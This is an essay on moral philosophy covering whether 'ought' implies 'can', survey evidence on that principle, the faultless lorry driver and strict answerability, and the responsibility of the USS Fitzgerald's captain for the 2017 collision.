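"Ought implies can" also applies to duties to take precautions and to explain what happened. A captain who drowned in a shipwreck has no duty to explain it, and nobody has a duty to inspect equipment they can't reach. But these duties require only the ability to inspect or explain, which people often have even when they can't ensure the result. A captain going to bed can't guarantee that the ship won't hit a rock, but can post a competent officer, leave clear orders and answer for the night's events in the morning.

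Goodin's own account of "seeing to it" is partly about precautions. It requires people to satisfy themselves that a process is under way that will produce the outcome, to check occasionally that it is still working, and to step in if it isn't. People can do all of this and still not get the outcome.

A result may still matter a great deal even when nobody has a duty to secure it any longer. In his 2024 paper, Vranas imagines a town whose only judge is severely allergic to dogs. A regulation bans dogs from the courthouse and makes one official solely responsible for keeping them out. The official dies, and the mayor has not yet appointed a successor. Vranas argues that it is still obligatory that there be no dogs in the courthouse, but not obligatory for anyone. Likewise, it may still be obligatory that the company file its return by five, though no person has a duty to bring that about. An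 organisation may badly need an outcome that none of its staff can guarantee, and naming one of them as responsible for it does not make that person able to guarantee it.

### Why a duty should require an ability

Vranas defends the principle with an argument about reasons. Anyone who has an obligation to do something has a reason to do it. A reason for action is always a reason for some potential action, just as a reason for belief is a reason for some potential belief. A person's potential actions are, by definition, those they have the ability and opportunity to perform. So people have obligations to do only what they can do.

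The argument depends on the disputed claim that people have reasons only for actions they can perform. An opponent can say that a person has reason to do whatever it would be good to do, possible or not. Vranas answers that someone under nuclear attack would then have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it. That sounds absurd, but it sounds less absurd to say that Adam, at half past five, has every reason to be with Brown at six, and someone who already thinks so is unlikely to accept the claim.

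Much therefore depends on whether Vranas can explain Adam's case. His own version concerns a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine but boards a plane to Seattle at half past eight. Both sides agree that the man's obligation to be there by nine eventually ends, because at one minute past nine nobody can be obliged to arrive by nine. They disagree only about whether it ends at nine or when the plane leaves.

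Vranas argues for the earlier time. Suppose you have promised to return a friend's rare book by nine, but yesterday you lost it in a distant country. At half past eight you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which your friend would like just as well. You clearly ought to buy it for your friend. If the old obligation were still in force, you would have to give your friend both copies by nine, and nobody thinks that. So the old obligation must already have ended. This shows that an obligation can end before its deadline, but Vranas admits it does not show that every obligation ends as soon as the person becomes unable to fulfil it.

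The principle does not let people off too easily, though that is the obvious objection to it. A man who has squandered his money may lose the duty to repay a debt by nine this morning, but he acquires a duty to repay it as soon as possible, perhaps with interest. The principle therefore does not imply that he no longer has to repay his debts, a suggestion the philosopher Michael Stocker called a bad joke. Similarly, the man on the plane must apologise. He is also to blame, because when he boarded he still had an obligation to be in Boston at nine, and so an obligation not to make that impossible. Vranas tests this with a case in which the woman rings just after he boards and cancels the wedding. He is then not to blame for missing it, but he is still to blame for getting on the plane, so the blame must come from the earlier act.

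Adam is in the same position. By half past five he has lost the duty to arrive at six, but he broke his obligation to Brown when he went into the cinema. In *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, Holly Smith (1976) discusses a teacher who promises students a list of paper topics for Wednesday, procrastinates, and arrives without it. She uses the case to question G. E. Moore's apparent view that if an action is right, it always was and always will be right. If duties change with time, it makes sense to ask when someone broke one.

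### Is the link only a matter of conversation?

Sinnott-Armstrong instead thought that "ought" merely suggests "can" in conversation. Telling people that they ought to do something is usually pointless unless they can do it, so listeners assume that they can. Listeners drop this assumption when the speaker has another purpose. Brown is complaining, not giving directions, and so can truly say that Adam ought to be there.

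Alex King, in *'Ought Implies Can'*, objects that the link between "ought" and "can" fails the standard tests for a conversational suggestion. A speaker should be able to cancel such a suggestion without sounding odd, as in "Some of the guests left, and in fact all of them did." King argues that speakers can seldom, if ever, cancel the "can" in this way, and that listeners cannot always work it out from the "ought". King also points out that people use the principle when thinking alone about what to do, with nobody to mislead. They mostly use it in reverse, reasoning that because Taylor cannot get out of bed, it is not true that he ought to be nursing his mother. These objections count heavily against the conversational view, but they do not show that the principle is true, and King rejects it on other grounds.

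John Turri (2017), in *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, keeps part of Sinnott-Armstrong's idea. He suggests that "ought" both describes people's responsibilities and encourages them to fulfil them, and that only the encouragement depends on whether they can. Brown could then be describing a responsibility Adam still has, while knowing it is useless to urge him to fulfil it. Vranas would interpret Brown's remark as blame, or as a statement of what would have been fitting. He notes that if Adam asked what he should do now, a sensible person would tell him to come as soon as he can.

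### What people say when researchers ask them

In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri tested whether ordinary people accept that "ought" implies "can". In the first of eight online experiments, participants read that Walter had promised to pick Brown up at the airport but was in a serious car accident and physically unable to go. They then chose one of four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Eighty per cent answered that Walter was obligated but not physically able. In another experiment, 93% said that a lifeguard had a duty to rescue two drowning swimmers although she could reach only one. Few participants blamed Walter or the lifeguard. In a separate group given the same kind of four-way choice about blame, 97% answered that Walter was neither blameworthy nor able.

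Miklos Kurthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that participants were just summarising a story in which someone first had an obligation and then became unable to meet it. They kept the airport story and changed the wording of the answers. With the original wording, 88% again chose "obligated" but "not able". Only 5% chose "obligated, even if" Walter is unable when the alternative was "not obligated, because" he is unable. They also asked 31 people who had chosen "obligated" but "not able" whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident, and 23 said no.

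Kurthy and colleagues then reran four of the stories, with small changes to make the inability plainer, and asked whether the person was "still obligated" under the circumstances. The results were very different from those of 2015:

| Story | Obligated though unable, four-option question (2015) | Still obligated, two-option question (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Promised airport pick-up, driver in a car accident | 80% | under 1% |
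| Playground safety worker, suddenly paralysed, sees broken glass | 88–98% | 14% |
| Lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| Bystander, suddenly paralysed, sees a child drowning | 88% | 27% |

In the playground story, the answers hardly changed when Kurthy and colleagues asked the question without the words "because" and "even if", which might have steered people towards the answer the researchers expected.

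Many of the participants who still answered "obligated" explained that they meant some other duty. They wrote that the lifeguard should at least try to save both swimmers, and that the playground worker should find some way to warn the children. The stories did not clearly rule out these duties to make an effort or take precautions. Others wrote that it was simply the person's job. Kurthy and colleagues think these people may have meant the obligations that normally go with a role, not the ones in force at that moment. People who say that a sleeping captain is responsible for the ship may often mean the same.

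The later experiments are the better test, but they don't explain one result from 2015. In that experiment, 95% of participants said that a man whose legs had been paralysed since birth ought to save a drowning girl. He had never been able to save her, so they can't have meant that he ought to save her only until he lost the ability. Kurthy and colleagues did not retest that version.

Unlike Adam, none of these people caused their own inability. Vladimir Chituc, Paul Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, tested a case much like Adam's. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want lunch and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated from −50 to 50 how much they agreed that at 11:45 it was "still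 true" that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% disagreed, but when Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed.

In a second experiment, judgments about what a person ought to do correlated with judgments of blame but not with judgments of ability. Chituc's group concluded that blame affects what people say someone ought to do, but the evidence is mixed. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the data from a third experiment and found that, among participants who agreed that the person was unable to act, "ought" judgments also correlated with judgments of ability (r = 0.32).

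Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) argue in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* that results like these refute the principle as most philosophers understand it. If "bachelor" entails "male", competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will not call Pat a bachelor. If "ought" entails "can" in the same way, they should not say that Adams ought to do what they know he can't. This is a fair challenge to Vranas, who holds that the principle is true by conceptual necessity. But he also holds that such entailments need not be obvious, and that people use "ought" to blame as well as to state obligations. The participants mostly said "ought" when Adams was at fault, so they may have been blaming him. Even if they weren't, a 60 to 40 split is poor evidence about what a word means.

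Surveys are even less able to show whether it is right to assign people duties they can't perform, because a majority could be wrong about how to treat people. The surveys do show fairly consistently that people rarely blame someone for failing to do the impossible unless that person caused their own inability.

### Unavoidable wrongs

Two other objections do not depend on anyone having caused their own inability. In *"Ought" and Ability* (2011), Peter Graham bases one of them on what bystanders may do. Take a surgeon who is about to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A bystander may use serious force to stop the surgeon, even though the five will then die. Presumably the bystander may still use force if the surgeon is under a compulsion and cannot stop. Graham thinks the best explanation is that the surgeon would be acting wrongly. If so, the surgeon ought to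 refrain from killing the patient even though he cannot.

A defender of the principle can reply that the patient's right not to be killed is enough to justify the force. Similarly, we may defend ourselves against a person who has been thrown off a roof at us, even though that person does nothing wrong. Vranas compares a pyromaniac having an uncontrollable fit to a malfunctioning robot, to which the idea of obligation does not apply. But many philosophers think that a patient's right against a surgeon simply is a duty that the surgeon owes the patient, so keeping the principle requires allowing that someone can infringe a right without breaking a duty.

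Lisa Tessman, in *Moral Failure* (2015), argues that some moral requirements remain in force when nobody can meet them. Most duties are negotiable in her view. If you miss lunch with a friend because you stopped to help at an accident, the duty to help overrides the duty to turn up, and you can make it up to the friend. Requirements that protect people from losses nothing could make up for are not negotiable. Tessman has written about a New Orleans hospital after Hurricane Katrina, where staff had no electricity and could neither evacuate all their patients nor care for them properly. She thinks people in that position may do the best anyone could and still fail morally.

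Some of these failures are compatible with "ought implies can". The lifeguard is able to save either swimmer, but not both. She can have a duty to save each one without having a duty that she is unable to fulfil, even though one of the two duties will go unfulfilled whatever she does. The principle is violated only if the two duties combine into a single duty to save both, which some philosophers deny.

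This reply won't cover a parent who cannot save a dying child. A defender of the principle has to say that the parent faces a terrible loss, and perhaps feels a fitting anguish, but has no duty to save the child. Many parents would find that a poor description of their experience, and Tessman takes such experience seriously as evidence. But she does not infer that anyone should blame the parent. The requirements she describes also come from love or from another person's desperate need. Even if she is right about them, it does not follow that an employer or a car maker may create new ones by assigning people results they cannot secure.

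## A lorry driver who kills a child without fault: answering for bad luck

In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds details that rule out fault: the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him. Unlike Adam, who made himself late by going to the cinema, this driver did nothing wrong beforehand. Blaming him would be unjust. Yet few people would think well of him if he told the child's parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

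### What the driver feels

Anyone who hears about the accident may regret it, but only the driver can feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which is regret about what he himself did, even though he did it unintentionally and without fault. Agent-regret usually comes with an urge to act. Sussman describes a driver who, unlike a witness on the pavement, wants to apologise and to compensate the family.

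Williams expected the driver's friends to try to talk him out of this feeling, and thought they would be right to. They would tell him that he could not have prevented the accident and should see it more as a spectator would. But Williams added that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

However, feeling guilty towards someone does not prove that one owes them anything. People who survive a disaster often feel guilty towards those who died, but they owe nobody anything for having survived. Sussman's title question arises because the driver seems to reproach himself while knowing that he did nothing wrong. Showing that he owes the parents something requires an argument that does not rest on how he feels.

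### Luck and blame

Thomas Nagel's reply to Williams, also published in 1976, turned the discussion towards blame. His problem, known as moral luck, arises when we judge people partly for things that depended on factors beyond their control. Crisp, in *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, traces the philosophical ideas behind the problem back at least to the Hellenistic period.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case like one of Nagel's. Two normally conscientious people forget to have their brakes checked, and both have a brake failure. A child is in the path of one of the cars. Most of us would blame that driver far more, and a court might send only that driver to prison. But the two were equally careless, and neither controlled whether a child was in the road. If people are responsible only for what they control, both deserve the same blame.

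Some philosophers accept that conclusion and think our ordinary reactions are mistaken. Nagel argued that we cannot apply the principle and stop there, because luck also affects the situations people face. A man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power, and a man who left Germany on business in 1930 might have become such an officer if he had stayed. Luck affects character too, since nobody chooses the temperament they start with. Finally, people's choices have causes that began before they were born. If we set aside everything that depends on these factors, Nagel wrote, the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". The control condition seems obviously right, but if we apply it consistently, nobody is responsible for anything.

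Nagel did not think this problem had a solution. But it does show that the consistency rule cannot require control over everything an outcome depends on, because no one has ever had that. "Control" in the rule has to mean ordinary influence over events, such as a driver has over a car with working brakes. Once the child had run out, Williams's driver did not have even that kind of control over the death.

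Nagel did not count the faultless driver as a case of moral luck. He thought such a driver would feel terrible but would have no reason to reproach himself. Luck increases blame only when the driver has done something wrong, such as not having his brakes checked. That leaves open whether bad luck can give a faultless person an obligation that has nothing to do with blame.

### Accepting more than fault requires

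In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), Susan Wolf agreed that two equally careless drivers are equally blameworthy, even if only one of them kills a child. But she thought it would be appalling if that driver felt no worse than the other. A driver who reasoned that only his carelessness mattered, and that its result was a matter of chance, would be treating himself as a pure will with no real connection to its effects on the world. But people are physical beings who live among others and affect them, often in ways they do not intend.

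Wolf concluded that taking responsibility for what one does and for its consequences is a virtue, though we have no name for it. Someone with this virtue interprets "what one does" broadly when doing so is burdensome. She compared it to generosity, which also means giving more than justice requires. A faultless driver can show this virtue too, for example by visiting the parents when he could have left everything to his insurer.

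The comparison with generosity also limits what Wolf's view can establish. Ungenerous people have a poor character, but those who would have benefited from a gift cannot usually complain that someone withheld what was theirs. If accepting responsibility is like generosity, the parents can hope that the driver will come and talk to them, and think less of him if he doesn't, but they have no right to that conversation.

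### Strict moral answerability

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener holds that they do have such a right. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he starts from the usual idea of answerability. An answerable person has to explain what they were trying to do and why it seemed right to them, not just say what happened, as a witness could. Sometimes they are also obliged to reply, especially to people they have harmed.

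Kiener's own contribution is a sufficient condition. A person is morally answerable for a harm if

1. the person caused the harm or contributed to causing it, and
2. the person had a prospective obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The lorry driver meets both parts of the condition. He caused the child's death, and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. A shopkeeper who had just sold the child a ball that rolled into the road also contributed to the death in a small way. But selling toys carries no obligation to guard against road accidents, so the condition does not make the shopkeeper answerable.

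A driver can take every precaution this obligation requires and still cause the harm. Kiener calls this answerability "strict", an idea he credits to Duff, because it requires no fault, negligence or ill will. It differs from strict liability in law, where having taken care is no defence. The driver must answer for the harm even if he took care, but he can escape blame by showing that he did.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

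Kiener came to this view through a puzzle he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox. He introduced it in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) and made it the starting point of his book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025). The paradox consists of three claims that are plausible one by one but inconsistent together. The conflict in his treatment of the case can be reconstructed like this:

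1. The driver owes the parents an answer for the child's death.
2. People owe an answer for a harm only if they are morally responsible for it.
3. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they were at fault.

Since the driver was not at fault, at least one of these claims must be false. If we reject the first, the driver owes the parents no answer, though he may owe them something else. If we reject the second, he owes an answer for some other reason, such as respect for people in grief. David Enoch has suggested a way to keep more of the claims. On his view, the driver is not responsible at first but ought to make himself responsible by declaring that he is.

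Kiener rejects the third claim. He thinks philosophers have looked for moral responsibility only where there might be blame, and so have missed a kind that does not require blame. Julie Tannenbaum, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame* (2018), also separates responsibility from wrongdoing, but on different grounds. In her account, responsibility depends on whether an action leaves the agent with something to make up for and someone to make it up to. If it does, the agent has a reason to respond that a bystander does not have.

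### Why an unmet reason might persist

Kiener's argument for strict answerability starts from a claim by John Gardner. Gardner wrote in *Wrongs and Faults* (2005) that if someone does not do what they had reason to do, "the reason does not evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. This holds even if the person was justified in not acting on it, and even if it is too late to act on it fully. Parents who had good reason to take their children to the beach today, but couldn't, should take them tomorrow, make it up to them another way, or at least apologise. Kiener adds that people who dismissed a reason once they had failed to act on it would not be taking seriously that it had ever applied to them.

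Kiener then asks what the next best thing is for a driver who had reason to avoid hitting anyone and has killed a child. He argues first that the driver must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would disrespect the child and the parents and hurt the parents further. By answering to the parents, the driver avoids this and acknowledges that the accident has connected him with people who were strangers to him the day before. Almost all the harm fell on their side, and the right to demand an answer now gives them some authority over him. Kiener thinks strict answerability best explains what ought to happen after such an accident, though he does not consider this argument conclusive.

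The argument is weakest in the step from Gardner's parents to the driver. The parents in the beach example did not do what they had reason to do. If the driver's obligation was to take precautions, he did what he had reason to do, because he took them all. Kiener admits that the driver fully met his obligation in that sense, but finds a failure in the gap between what the precautions were for and what happened. His argument therefore requires that the driver had a reason that concerned the result itself, beyond the duty to be careful.

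The driver plausibly had a reason to avoid the child even when he could no longer stop. Careful driving matters because it keeps people alive, and a driver who cared only about having followed the rules would have missed their point. But Vranas, who thinks that people have reasons only for actions they can perform, would say that the driver's reason disappeared once he could not stop. Vranas could still accept that the driver now owes the parents something. The accident might create a new duty, much as the debtor who squandered his money acquires a duty to repay it later, although the driver, unlike the debtor, broke no earlier duty. Kiener leaves open whether the old reason persists or a new duty replaces it, and says that the answer does not affect his purpose.

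The source of the driver's duty makes some difference. If the duty continues his reason not to kill the child, it is natural to say he is answering for the death. If it arises only afterwards, from the need to treat grieving people with respect, it is less clear that he is responsible for anything that happened before they asked.

### Shoemaker's objection

David Shoemaker, in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), holds that people are answerable only for what reflects the quality of their judgment. A harmful result reflects it if the person still endorses their reason for acting, or if it makes sense for them to review the decision and change something for next time. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug with a known risk, and the patient dies. Whether the doctor stands by the prescription or resolves never to take that risk again, it makes sense to ask why they took it. The lorry driver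 had no reason for hitting the child that he could endorse, and he has nothing to change, because he drove as he should. Shoemaker concludes that he is not answerable.

When we ask people why they did something, we assume they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. The driver had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against hitting the child, so it seems pointless to demand his reasons. Someone who reasons this way may well regard "strict answerability" as a contradiction in terms, a charge Kiener takes up in his 2024 article.

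A defender of Kiener's view can reply that the driver had no opportunity to avoid the collision in the last second, but had plenty of opportunity to take precautions earlier. He chose his speed, decided how closely to watch the parked cars, and set out with or without checking his brakes. The parents' questions are about those choices, and he had reasons for all of them.

This is a good reply to the charge that the demand makes no sense, but it may imply that Shoemaker is partly right. If the driver gives reasons only for how he drove, perhaps he is answerable only for how he drove, and the death just explains why the parents are entitled to ask. Kiener thinks the driver must also acknowledge that he killed their child. Shoemaker could agree that decency requires this but deny that it counts as answering, and then the two would disagree mostly about what "answering" means.

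### Is this responsibility beyond control?

The appeal to earlier opportunities may seem to make responsibility depend on control after all. If the driver is answerable because he could have taken precautions, then his responsibility rests on earlier control, as everyone already accepts for the drunk driver, and Kiener has not described responsibility without control.

The two drivers differ in whether using their earlier control properly would have prevented the accident. The drunk driver could have prevented his by not drinking or by leaving the car at home. The lorry driver did use his earlier control properly, and the child died anyway. He could have prevented the death by not driving that day, but every driver who has had an accident could have avoided it that way, and nobody had reason to ask that of him.

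If a thousand equally careful drivers take the same street on the same morning, they all have the same control over the risk of hitting a child. Yet only one kills a child and has to answer to the grieving parents. Since their control was the same, the difference is due to luck. That driver is therefore answerable for something beyond his control in the sense that matters to the consistency rule, which is that he could not have prevented it by doing what he ought to have done.

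Still, some earlier control is part of why the lorry driver is answerable. If "ought" implies "can", nobody has an obligation to take precautions they cannot take, so everyone who meets the second half of Kiener's condition had some influence over the risk. A passenger asleep in the cab had none, so the parents have nothing to ask him about. Duff's driver who had the fit is a harder case. Duff lets him deny that the collision was his doing, but on Kiener's condition he may well be answerable, though his answer would be very short, because he drove the car onto that road with a driver's obligations.

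The driver is also able to fulfil the duty to answer. He couldn't save the child, but he can describe the accident and say he is sorry. If he hit his head and remembers nothing, Kiener allows that it may be enough to acknowledge what he did or apologise. Blame without control is unfair partly because it imposes a serious burden on someone who could not have avoided it. Being asked for an explanation is also a burden, especially for a driver who is in shock, but it is a much smaller one, and a good explanation protects him from blame.

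Kiener's condition is harder to apply to people who did nothing at the time, such as the sleeping captain, because it requires that they caused or contributed to the harm, and he sets aside the difficulties that omissions raise.

### Sympathy and help without an answer

A simpler account leaves out answerability. On this account, the driver owes the parents sympathy and whatever help he can give, as decent people owe anyone in terrible trouble. His part in the accident may make him especially suited to help, but it does not oblige him to explain himself.

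An advantage of this account is that a faultless man does not have to defend himself. People who demand an explanation from him may find it hard not to blame him. Jake Wojtowicz shares this concern in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*. He thinks that people who harm others by accident should respond to their victims, but that we need to work out how they can do so without being blamed. He looks for models in tort law, which can make people pay for harm they did not intend, and in restorative justice, which brings those who caused a harm together with those who suffered it.

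Suppose the driver pays for the funeral, writes a kind letter and weeps when he meets the parents, but refuses to say how the accident happened. The parents would surely feel that something was missing, though on the simpler account nothing is, because he has given sympathy and help. They want to know whether he was looking at the road, and he may be the only person who can tell them. His money and kindness would not replace an explanation, and a stranger who offered the same money and kindness would not owe them one.

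The parents' claim is weaker when the driver can tell them nothing new, for example because a camera in the cab recorded the accident and the police have cleared him. Kiener thinks that they may still demand to hear from the driver himself that he took care, and that he still owes it to them. This is the least certain part of his view. The parents may badly want to hear it, but that does not give them a right to it, and a kind driver would tell them in any case. After most accidents, though, people do not know at first whether the driver was careful, and asking him is a fair way to start finding out.

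### What the parents may ask

Suppose the driver and the parents meet a month after the accident. The mother asks whether he saw their daughter before he hit her. He tells them that she ran out between two parked vans, about eight metres ahead of him. He was doing 40 kilometres an hour. A driver needs roughly a second to see a danger and start to brake, and at that speed a lorry covers eleven metres in a second, so the lorry reached her before he could brake.

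The father asks the driver why he was doing 40 in a street where children live. This is a fair question even if 40 was below the limit, because a legal speed is not always a safe one. The driver says he had slowed down when he saw the vans, and that the pavements had looked empty. When the parents ask about the brakes, he says a mechanic had inspected them the week before. Then he says that he killed their daughter, that nothing he says can make up for it, and that he is sorry.

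The parents were entitled to ask all this, but not to make him confess to carelessness he wasn't guilty of, or to have him punished. His apology is not a confession either. Similarly, for civil claims in English law, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

If he had answered that he was reading a message on his phone, the parents would have had a reason to blame him. But blame requires a fault, and his answers reveal none. The parents may go on grieving and never want to see him again, but they have no further complaint against him. Where everyone already knows the facts, Kiener thinks a single sentence can be enough: "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control."

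The child's parents may not believe the driver. Kiener's book draws on reverse burdens of proof, which require a defendant in a criminal trial to prove some part of the defence. The driver is in a somewhat similar position because he has to show that he took care, and he may be unable to do so if there was no camera or witness. His duty was to answer honestly, and he has done so. The lack of proof leaves the parents uncertain, but it is not a reason to treat him as guilty.

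The parents may also have questions for other people. The haulage firm can explain how much time its schedule allowed for that street, and the council can explain why it let vans park where they hid the pavement. Whoever was looking after the girl may also have something to explain. Kiener thinks that a person's answerability does not shrink as more people become involved, so the driver would owe the parents the same answer even if all the others had given theirs.

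## A naval captain asleep when the ship collides

Unlike the lorry driver, who was at the wheel, Commander Bryce Benson was in bed when his ship, the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald, collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan. It was about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June 2017. Seven of his sailors died when the sea flooded the compartment where they slept. The Crystal's bow tore away the outer wall of Benson's cabin, and sailors broke down his door with a sledgehammer to reach him.

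Benson had been captain for 35 days. Over the next two years the Navy dismissed him from command, reprimanded him, charged him with homicide, dropped the charges and censured him. It held throughout that a captain's responsibility is "absolute". That principle can justify some but not all of these measures.

### The night of the collision

The Fitzgerald's crew had spent the day loading ammunition, landing helicopters and running small boats. Benson left the bridge at eleven, and his second-in-command and the navigator left about five minutes later. A junior officer, Sarah Coppock, was then in charge of the bridge as officer of the deck.

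Benson's standing orders required the watch to tell him about ships that came within three nautical miles. According to the timeline in the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the watch told him once, at 12:34, about four ships passing 1,500 yards away. Between 11:50 and 1:08 they failed to make at least five other reports, including one when the Fitzgerald crossed about 650 yards in front of another ship. At 1:22 Coppock's assistant, who had seen the Crystal approaching, suggested slowing down. Coppock replied that this would complicate the traffic picture. When she saw the danger, she ordered a turn to the right, withdrew the order, and then ordered a turn to the left, which the crew began only about a minute before the impact. The Crystal's crew also reacted too late. Nobody woke Benson, although his cabin was 30 seconds' walk away, according to the American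 news organisation ProPublica.

### From dismissal to censure

In August 2017 Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the 7th Fleet, relieved Benson of command and gave him a letter of reprimand. The reprimand was a "non-judicial punishment", a limited penalty that a commander can impose without a trial and on a lower standard of proof. Benson gave up his right to appeal because a Navy lawyer told him that he could not return to the United States, where he needed treatment for his injuries, until the appeal was over. Aucoin shook his hand and told him, "That's done now."

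Days later another destroyer in the same fleet, the USS John S. McCain, collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died. Congress summoned the head of the Navy, Admiral John Richardson. In January 2018 the Navy announced that it was charging both captains with negligent homicide. ProPublica found no earlier case in the Navy's modern history of a captain charged with homicide or manslaughter over an accident, though the Navy said there had been one in 1975.

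In June 2018, the admiral in charge of the prosecutions dropped the homicide charge after five months but kept two others, negligently hazarding a vessel and dereliction of duty resulting in death (USNI News, 2018). That December, a military judge ruled that public statements by Richardson and his deputy had created apparent "unlawful command influence", in which superiors sway, or seem to sway, a military trial. A month later, the judge disqualified the admiral in charge for failing to stay impartial.

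In April 2019 Richardson dismissed all the remaining charges, and the Secretary of the Navy, Richard Spencer, issued a public letter of censure. The letter accused Benson of "ineffective leadership and poor judgement", Navy Times reported. Benson retired with his rank at the end of that year, without a court having decided whether he was guilty of any offence.

### What "absolute" means

Under article 0802 of the Navy's regulations, the "responsibility of the commanding officer for his or her command is absolute", except where a competent authority or another regulation relieves the captain of it. The captain's authority is "commensurate with his or her responsibility." Captains may delegate the execution of details, but delegating "shall in no way relieve the commanding officer of continued responsibility" for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command.

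The second sentence presents as fact one half of the consistency rule, that responsibility should not exceed authority. The article has no similar sentence about ability. A regulation that authorizes a captain to give orders can't also provide a crew able to carry them out.

In 1975, the cruiser USS Belknap collided with the aircraft carrier John F. Kennedy, and seven sailors died. Junge (2018) writes in *In Search of Accountability at Sea* that investigators recommended only a punitive letter for the Belknap's captain, Walter Shafer, but the Navy tried him for violating regulations and for dereliction of duty. The court-martial acquitted him of all charges in 1976. The case established that the article on command responsibility was "a guideline for performance", which courts could not enforce with criminal penalties.

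Admiral James Holloway, then head of the Navy, worried that the verdict would weaken accountability, so he wrote to every admiral and commanding officer. He insisted that a captain's responsibility was absolute, as it had been for centuries. But he added that this principle "is not a test for measuring the criminal responsibility of a commanding officer". To convict a captain, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he personally broke a specific provision of military criminal law. It is not enough that his ship collided and he commanded it imperfectly. Holloway wrote that an acquittal clears a captain of the crime but does not reduce his responsibility as commanding officer.

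On this reading, "absolute" describes the extent of a captain's role and accountability, but criminal liability still requires personal fault. A court could convict Hart's drunken captain, but could not convict someone merely for having been in command.

Later verdicts fit Holloway's distinction. In 1990 a court-martial acquitted Commander John Cochrane of negligence after his ship, the USS Kinkaid, collided with a Panamanian merchant vessel. The collision crushed the ship's navigator in his bunk and injured 17 other sailors. Cochrane had been asleep in his cabin, and his officers had put the ship in danger without telling him. Junge found two captains convicted at court-martial for operational decisions since Shafer's trial, and both had made the decisions themselves. One ran his ship aground off Hawaii and faced charges that included being drunk on duty. The other gave a boatload of Vietnamese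 refugees food and water but sailed away, and at least 31 of them reportedly died. Junge had only these four trials to go on when he predicted in January 2018 that a court would probably acquit Benson too.

### What Benson could have changed

Benson had no control over the ship at half past one. If he was to blame, it was for earlier decisions whose dangers he could and should have foreseen.

Spencer's letter of censure concentrated on Benson's absence from the bridge. Navy Times' *Here's the Fitzgerald CO's side of the story* (2019) describes Benson's 18-page rebuttal, in which he wrote that no captain can direct everything at all times and that he had already spent more than 12 hours on the bridge that day. This is a good defence of going to bed, but a weaker answer to Spencer's other complaint, that Benson could have told his second-in-command or the navigator to supervise the watch. Benson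 answered that he hadn't thought more supervision would reduce the risks he could foresee. He had another chance to reconsider when he learned, in the call at 12:34, that four ships were passing less than a mile away.

A captain cannot guarantee safety even by being on the bridge. The McCain's captain had been there for four hours when the ship collided. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), his order to divide the steering and engine controls between two sailors started the confusion that led to the accident.

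Benson also approved the watch team, which he called one of the most experienced in his squadron. The Navy's own investigation found that everyone on it was qualified. Yet the collision report found that the ship's officers did not know the international rules for avoiding collisions well enough, and that members of the watch did not understand the basics of radar. Both findings can be true if the Navy qualified people who weren't competent, and the wider review did call for more rigorous qualification. If so, Benson had some excuse for trusting the team's qualifications. But the ship had nearly collided with another vessel in mid-May, about when he took command, and its leaders made no effort to find out why.

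Investigators judged the ship's speed of 20 knots unsafe in such traffic, and its route did not account for the local shipping lanes. Benson had chosen to try to get four hours ahead of schedule so that the crew could repeat engineering drills, after a fire during a drill ten days earlier. But other ships regularly took the same route, and Coppock could have slowed down at any time.

Benson's standing orders were clear, and the watch ignored them. But Spencer blamed him for not revising them to allow for broken equipment, including a radar control with a taped-over button. Benson replied that the ship had more than 2,100 defects and that nobody could issue 2,100 temporary orders. But few of those defects can have affected the crew's ability to see other ships, and he could have dealt with those few first. His better point was that nobody had told him the broken button was stopping the crew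 from doing their work.

### What he could not change

Other causes lay outside his control. ProPublica found that nearly 40% of the crew had changed during eight months in the repair yard, according to extracts in USNI Blog's *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see*. The ship had about 270 of the 303 sailors it was supposed to have. The senior post for training sailors to steer had been empty for more than two years, and the radar technician was on medical leave with no replacement. The ship had passed only 7 of the Navy's 22 required certification tests. The Navy had postponed training and repairs to send it on missions.

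His superiors had known about these problems. In March 2017 the ship's combat officer, Ritarsha Furqan, told Benson's predecessor that the crew was not ready and asked whether he had told his superiors. Furqan recalled in Navy Times' *A watery hell* (2019) that he replied, "They know." Aucoin had repeatedly asked for more sailors, more ships and more time to train. The Navy's wider review found that in all four of its accidents in the western Pacific that year, decisions at headquarters had left ships unready to operate safely.

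Benson had the authority to refuse to sail. He told ProPublica that he would have refused if he had thought his watch could not avoid a large tanker, but that the Navy would then have left him on the pier and found someone else to take the ship out. Refusing therefore probably would not have kept the ship in port. His remark also confirms that he had judged the watch fit to sail, and he can fairly be asked to defend that judgment.

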